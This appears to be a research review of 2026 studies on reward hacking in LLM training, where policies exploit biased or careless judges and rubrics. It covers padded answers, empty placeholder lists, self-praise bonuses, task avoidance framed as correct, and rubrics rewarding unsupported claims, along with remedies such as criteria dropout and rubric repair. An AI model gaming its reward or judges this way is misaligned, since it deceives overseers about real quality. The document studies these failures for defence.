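Wang and colleagues, who split a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, built a critic that always has a better assessment available than the reward it gives. Qwen3.5-27B scores each answer against the rubric. The same model, with a different prompt, checks whether the answer contains one irrelevant feature: particular words, a blessing, praise of itself or a fixed layout. The reward is

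reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The bonus is large, since the researchers count a rubric score above 0.5 as a success. They trained a small policy, Qwen3-4B, in eight runs, once with each of the four features on instruction-following tasks and once with each on health questions. In six runs, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

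The sound assessment was part of the reward throughout these runs, but it didn't protect the reward from exploitation. A critic whose scores reflect both sound knowledge and a bias should fail in the same way unless the knowledge outweighs the bias.

*Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that policies began to exploit these biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited two of the eight. Both figures match the original paper, in which Wang and colleagues date the start of exploitation from the step at which the gap between reward and rubric score and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature have both passed a threshold. The two exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following tasks and the fixed layout in the health questions. They suspect that answers with these features are too rare in those tasks for the policy to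 find the bonus in the time available. The critic was just as biased in those two runs as in the others, so a training run without exploitation is poor evidence that a critic is sound.

Policies found a bonus sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature it rewarded. In the instruction-following tasks, the odds of using the favoured words were 1.09 times as high for successful answers as for failed ones, and exploitation began at step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53 and exploitation began at step 478. Six runs can only suggest a pattern. If it holds, policies should find a bonus for length among the first, because longer answers are often better.

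Developers don't see a clean score in an ordinary run, so Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches the training logs for exploitation. It sees the prompts, answers and scores at each step but not how the judge works. According to Gupta and Joshi, it flagged all six exploited runs.

### Two critics on medicine and science

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, added no artificial bias. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini's rubric-based scores as the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded Qwen's answers to 1,000 other health questions against criteria written by doctors. Sonnet's score, which served as the gold score, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%.

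The decline was steeper in a separate run on science questions, where the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then, every answer ran to the maximum permitted length, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Yang and colleagues point out that a constant difference in strictness between the two judges couldn't produce these curves, because it would leave a gap of fixed size. Sonnet's errors might have changed as the policy's answers changed, but the empty lists suggest that the decline was real. The result doesn't show whether GPT-4o-mini could have recognised the lists as empty, since nobody asked it.

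Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared GPT-4o-mini with a stronger critic, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models checked the critics' verdicts on each criterion, and the researchers measured how much of what the policy had just learned was worthless:

exploitation rate = (newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (newly credited criteria)

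Each criterion counts in proportion to its weight in the rubric.

| Critic | Agreement with the panel, medicine | Agreement with the panel, science | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 92% | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

*Two critics in the tests by Mahmoud and colleagues. Agreement was measured before training.*

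The rate can rise because exploits become more common or because real improvements become rarer. In either case, training against GPT-4o-mini eventually lowered the policy's HealthBench score, which peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained against the stronger critic was still improving at its last checkpoint.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the critic gave full credit for meeting part of a requirement. In 35%, it credited something the answer had left unsaid, and in 29%, it accepted a related point or the right general topic instead of the specific claim. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

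These errors look more like careless checking than ignorance of what patients or students want. A critic can know that a warning and a dose are different and still mark a criterion that requires both as met when it finds only one. Splitting the criterion in two would test this, because the split adds no knowledge. If the critic then gave credit for the dose but not for the missing warning, the fault lay in how it checked.

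Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a better judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its context, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. This measure followed the panel's scores closely in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's best score. GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so it did not show when to stop.

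### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the critic unchanged. At each training step, they ignore a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria when they compute the reward, but always keep at least three. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, so the scores remain comparable.

Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer has no lead at all half of the time, whereas the second loses its whole lead only once in 16 times. In general, with a share f of the criteria dropped,

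variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × (sum of the squared leads on each criterion)

which is 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second when f is 0.5. An exploit that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well organised", therefore earns a much less dependable reward than an answer that is better all round. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established that it explains their results.

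Dropping half of the criteria raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. It hardly changed the peak, but it reduced the fall in the science score after the peak from 21.5 points to 16.4. Gains were uneven in smaller policies, and each figure comes from a single run.

Rubrics often contain several criteria that reward nearly the same thing. If three of them reward headings, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a group removes all three half the time, and this improved the gold score further in both fields and at every model size. In medicine, a method that gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than using no remedy.

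The critic's prompt and weights never changed, so its scores drew on the same knowledge with dropout as without it. Dropout improved the results by making an exploit harder to learn, so the improvement isn't evidence about the critic's knowledge.

### When the criteria are at fault

A critic can also apply its criteria correctly and still reward the wrong answer. To separate faults in the rubric from faults in the judge, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy trained against the stronger critic with the untrained model. Strong judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained policy, but those that assessed overall quality without a rubric preferred the untrained model, on 78.4% of prompts according to Gupta and Joshi.

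Training had mainly improved completeness and other criteria that ask whether something is present. Accuracy, relevance, conciseness and overall quality had declined. All the criteria in these datasets had positive weights, so an answer could gain by including more but lose nothing for a false claim or a useless paragraph. With such a rubric, even a critic that recognises padding every time has no way to mark it down. (The judges without a rubric were language models too, so their preference is not the last word on which answers people would choose.)

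In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for criteria that reward dishonest answers. Each of their 169 tasks supplies a small set of documents and requires a firm conclusion that the documents can't support. One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of Covid-19, although the documents report no trials of prevention. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for it that gave full credit for a probability of 0.0%, on the grounds that no trial existed. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained why no figure was available scored 36.

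The judge, Claude Haiku, followed the rubric correctly when it gave these scores. The mistake was in the rubric's criteria, which treated missing evidence as evidence of no effect.

Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks. Another model then wrote answers meant to score well by any means, and a checker compared them with a certificate stating what the documents allowed. An answer counted as an exploit if it violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest answer. Exploits occurred on 8% to 26% of tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, rubrics based on the certificates led to no exploits.

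Qin and colleagues also tried instructing three models to make sure that their rubrics rewarded faithful use of the evidence, without mentioning that the questions were unanswerable. On the difficult tasks, exploits fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop is hard to attribute to chance, and even that is doubtful after allowing for three comparisons. The instruction may have led the models to use some knowledge they hadn't been using, but most of the exploits remained.

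These percentages depend heavily on the checker. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the share of exploits was 33% with one checking model and 76% with another. Also, nobody trained a policy on these rubrics. A single attempt by a capable attacker shows that an exploit exists, but a weaker policy might never write it.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models can write sounder criteria than they usually do. A model drafts a rubric, writes a bad answer that satisfies it, and revises the rubric to catch the fault. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also puts Paris in Asia. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go.

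The same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the rubrics, attacked them, judged the faults and made the repairs. The only outside input was another model's pass-or-fail verdicts on the criteria, so most of the seven points must have come from knowledge that Gemini already had but didn't use when it wrote a rubric directly. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics scored best at the end of training in 13 of 15 comparisons, but final scores can't show whether the policies found new exploits along the way.

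### Critics that reason before scoring

More reasoning is perhaps the most direct way to let a critic use what it knows. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, scoring answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's.

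Reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on a fixed set of answers, but they behaved very differently as critics. Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges earned more and more from their critic while the gold score fell. Gupta and Joshi summarise this as exploitation at every size of judge, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In the comparison that Liu and colleagues highlight, a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters produced a policy with a high gold score, whereas a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion led to severe reward hacking.

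When the researchers read the policy's answers, they found that it had learned to avoid the task and to present this as the correct response. The gold judge scored these answers highly, so the rising gold score, usually taken as a sign of real improvement, wrongly suggested that reasoning had solved the problem. GPT-4.1 made the same error, although it had played no part in the training. On a standard test of creative writing, it preferred this policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

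Reasoning therefore made the critic's score match the gold score, but both scores still differed from what a reader would want. This may be partly because the reasoning judges had copied the gold judge's way of thinking, including its weaknesses. Policies trained with judges that learned to reason without seeing the gold judge's reasoning scored lower with the gold judge. But copying can't explain why GPT-4.1 was fooled.

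Instructions and scoring criteria, like reasoning, failed to protect the reward in this setting. Liu and colleagues' early runs had produced answers designed to win high scores dishonestly, so they added a rule against such answers to the judge's prompt. The policies still found a dishonest answer that worked. Giving the judges that scored immediately a rubric written by the gold judge didn't produce strong policies either.

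gpt-oss-120b may still know that someone who asks for a story wants a story. Asking it directly whether the user got what they asked for, both for these answers and for justified refusals, would show whether it does. If it does, then a judge can reason at length and still fail to apply something simple that it knows.

### Telling a judge to ignore length

The simplest remedy for verbosity bias is to tell the judge to ignore length, but that instruction's effect is hard to isolate. In "Opening LLM Judges", the prompt that raised accuracy told judges to ignore both length and position, so the gain can't be attributed to the length instruction alone. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to disregard length, and padding still swayed the 2026 models. They didn't run the same judges without the instruction, so the size of its effect is unknown.

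Soumik compared several strategies for reducing bias in five judges. On MT-Bench, five combinations of judge and strategy significantly improved agreement with human raters, by 4.5 to 11.5 percentage points. But better agreement doesn't necessarily mean less verbosity bias. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's agreement but also shifted its judgments towards longer answers.

These tests all use fixed answers. In training, an instruction to ignore length has to keep working against a policy that can make padding look like content. The rule that Liu and colleagues added shows how a general warning can fail.

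Developers can also train the judge itself. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish judgement errors, which come from missing knowledge or poor reasoning, from judgement biases, which come from irrelevant features. Their measure of bias counts only cases that the judge got right before they added an irrelevant feature, so a judge's general ignorance doesn't inflate it. They then trained judges on pairs in which the worse answer had a feature such as extra length, flattery or a confident tone. They report that this reduced the biases and largely preserved the judges' general ability. Such training may be useful to developers, but its success can't show what the judge knew beforehand, because training can teach a judge something new as well as get it to use what it already knows.

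### Which flaw a policy finds

A critic usually has many flaws, and a policy exploits only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one would come first. Their judges compared answers to maths problems with an answer key, so the errors concern attention rather than values. The exploits were 14 kinds of answer with no mathematical content, which some judges nevertheless marked as correct. The prediction rests on a quantity the researchers call exposure:

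exposure = answers per step × share that use the exploit × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, an exploit that appears in 2% of answers and succeeds 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5% of answers and succeeds 90% of the time earns about 1.2. Training should favor the first, even though the second is more likely to fool the judge each time it appears.

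Policies exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time the first flaw they exploited was the one with the highest exposure, as predicted. The flaw that fooled the judge most often was exploited first in only six of those 12 runs. Policies did not exploit any flaw with an exposure below 1.92 in the main runs, which lasted 300 steps.

These results come from policies that the researchers had prepared by mixing the exploits into their earlier training. Without that preparation, only 19 of 174,760 answers contained an exploit, and training led to no exploitation. So the experiment shows which exploit comes to dominate once a policy produces several, but it is weaker evidence of how often unprepared policies find one.

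Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. When only one answer in a group of eight earns a reward, its advantage is about 2.5. If six of the eight earn it, each gets about 0.5. An exploit on a hard problem is often the only answer in its group that earns a reward, so it has much more influence on the policy.

In four further runs, the researchers blocked one exploit with a fixed rule, as a developer might after discovering it. The policy switched to another exploit in every run, and exposure had predicted which one in three of the four. Exploits also replaced each other without any intervention. Once most answers in a group use the same exploit, those answers no longer score above the group's average, and an exploit that the judge accepts more often can replace it.

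Gupta and Joshi describe a similar limit to training judges against known exploits. In one study, such training cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers per run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse caused by them. A new search against the improved judges still found inputs that they wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

A more knowledgeable judge can be easier to exploit during training. The judges that Lyu and colleagues measured had a balanced accuracy of 93% to 99% on ordinary answers, yet one accepted an empty answer on 63% of problems. That judge was more accurate than the model it was built from, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original model in only one. The most resistant judge, xVerify, has only half a billion parameters and presumably knows far less than the larger judges, but it almost never accepted an empty answer,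 and no policy exploited it.

### What the outcomes say about knowledge

The training runs give little direct support to either side, because most of the remedies changed something other than how the critic used its knowledge.

| What happened | Where | What it implies about the critic's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A sound score inside the reward failed to prevent exploitation | Bonuses added by Wang and colleagues | Knowing better isn't enough |
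| A model improved its own criteria by attacking them | Attack and repair of rubrics | The model had knowledge that it wasn't using |
| A general instruction reduced exploits but left most of them | Rubrics for unanswerable questions | Some unused knowledge, perhaps |
| Reasoning and a warning led to an exploit that also fooled the gold judge | Tests by Liu and colleagues | Unclear without a direct question |
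| Blocking one exploit led to another | Tests by Lyu and colleagues | Nothing, since a fixed rule did the blocking |
| Dropping criteria slowed the decline | Medical and science questions | Nothing, since the critic stayed the same |

Elicitation is most likely to fix exploits in which the critic skips a check it can carry out, such as whether a response meets both halves of a requirement or contains the content its outline promises. Other exploits reappear in new forms because the policy keeps searching, and a critic that knows empty lists are worthless may not know what is wrong with the next exploit.

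A fuller test would follow a critic through several exploits. The tester trains a policy until the gold score falls, then asks the critic directly about answers that use the exploit, mixed with honest ones. If the critic recognises the exploit, the tester changes the prompt to require closer checking, without describing the exploit, and resumes training from a checkpoint shortly before the decline. A second run continues with the old prompt for comparison. The tester repeats the procedure whenever the policy finds another exploit. Each time, people check a sample of the highest-scoring answers in case the policy has fooled the gold judge as well.

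If the critic recognises every exploit when asked, its knowledge is broad and the problem is how it scores answers. If it recognises the first few but calls later ones good answers, the search has found exploits beyond the critic's knowledge, and better prompts won't help.
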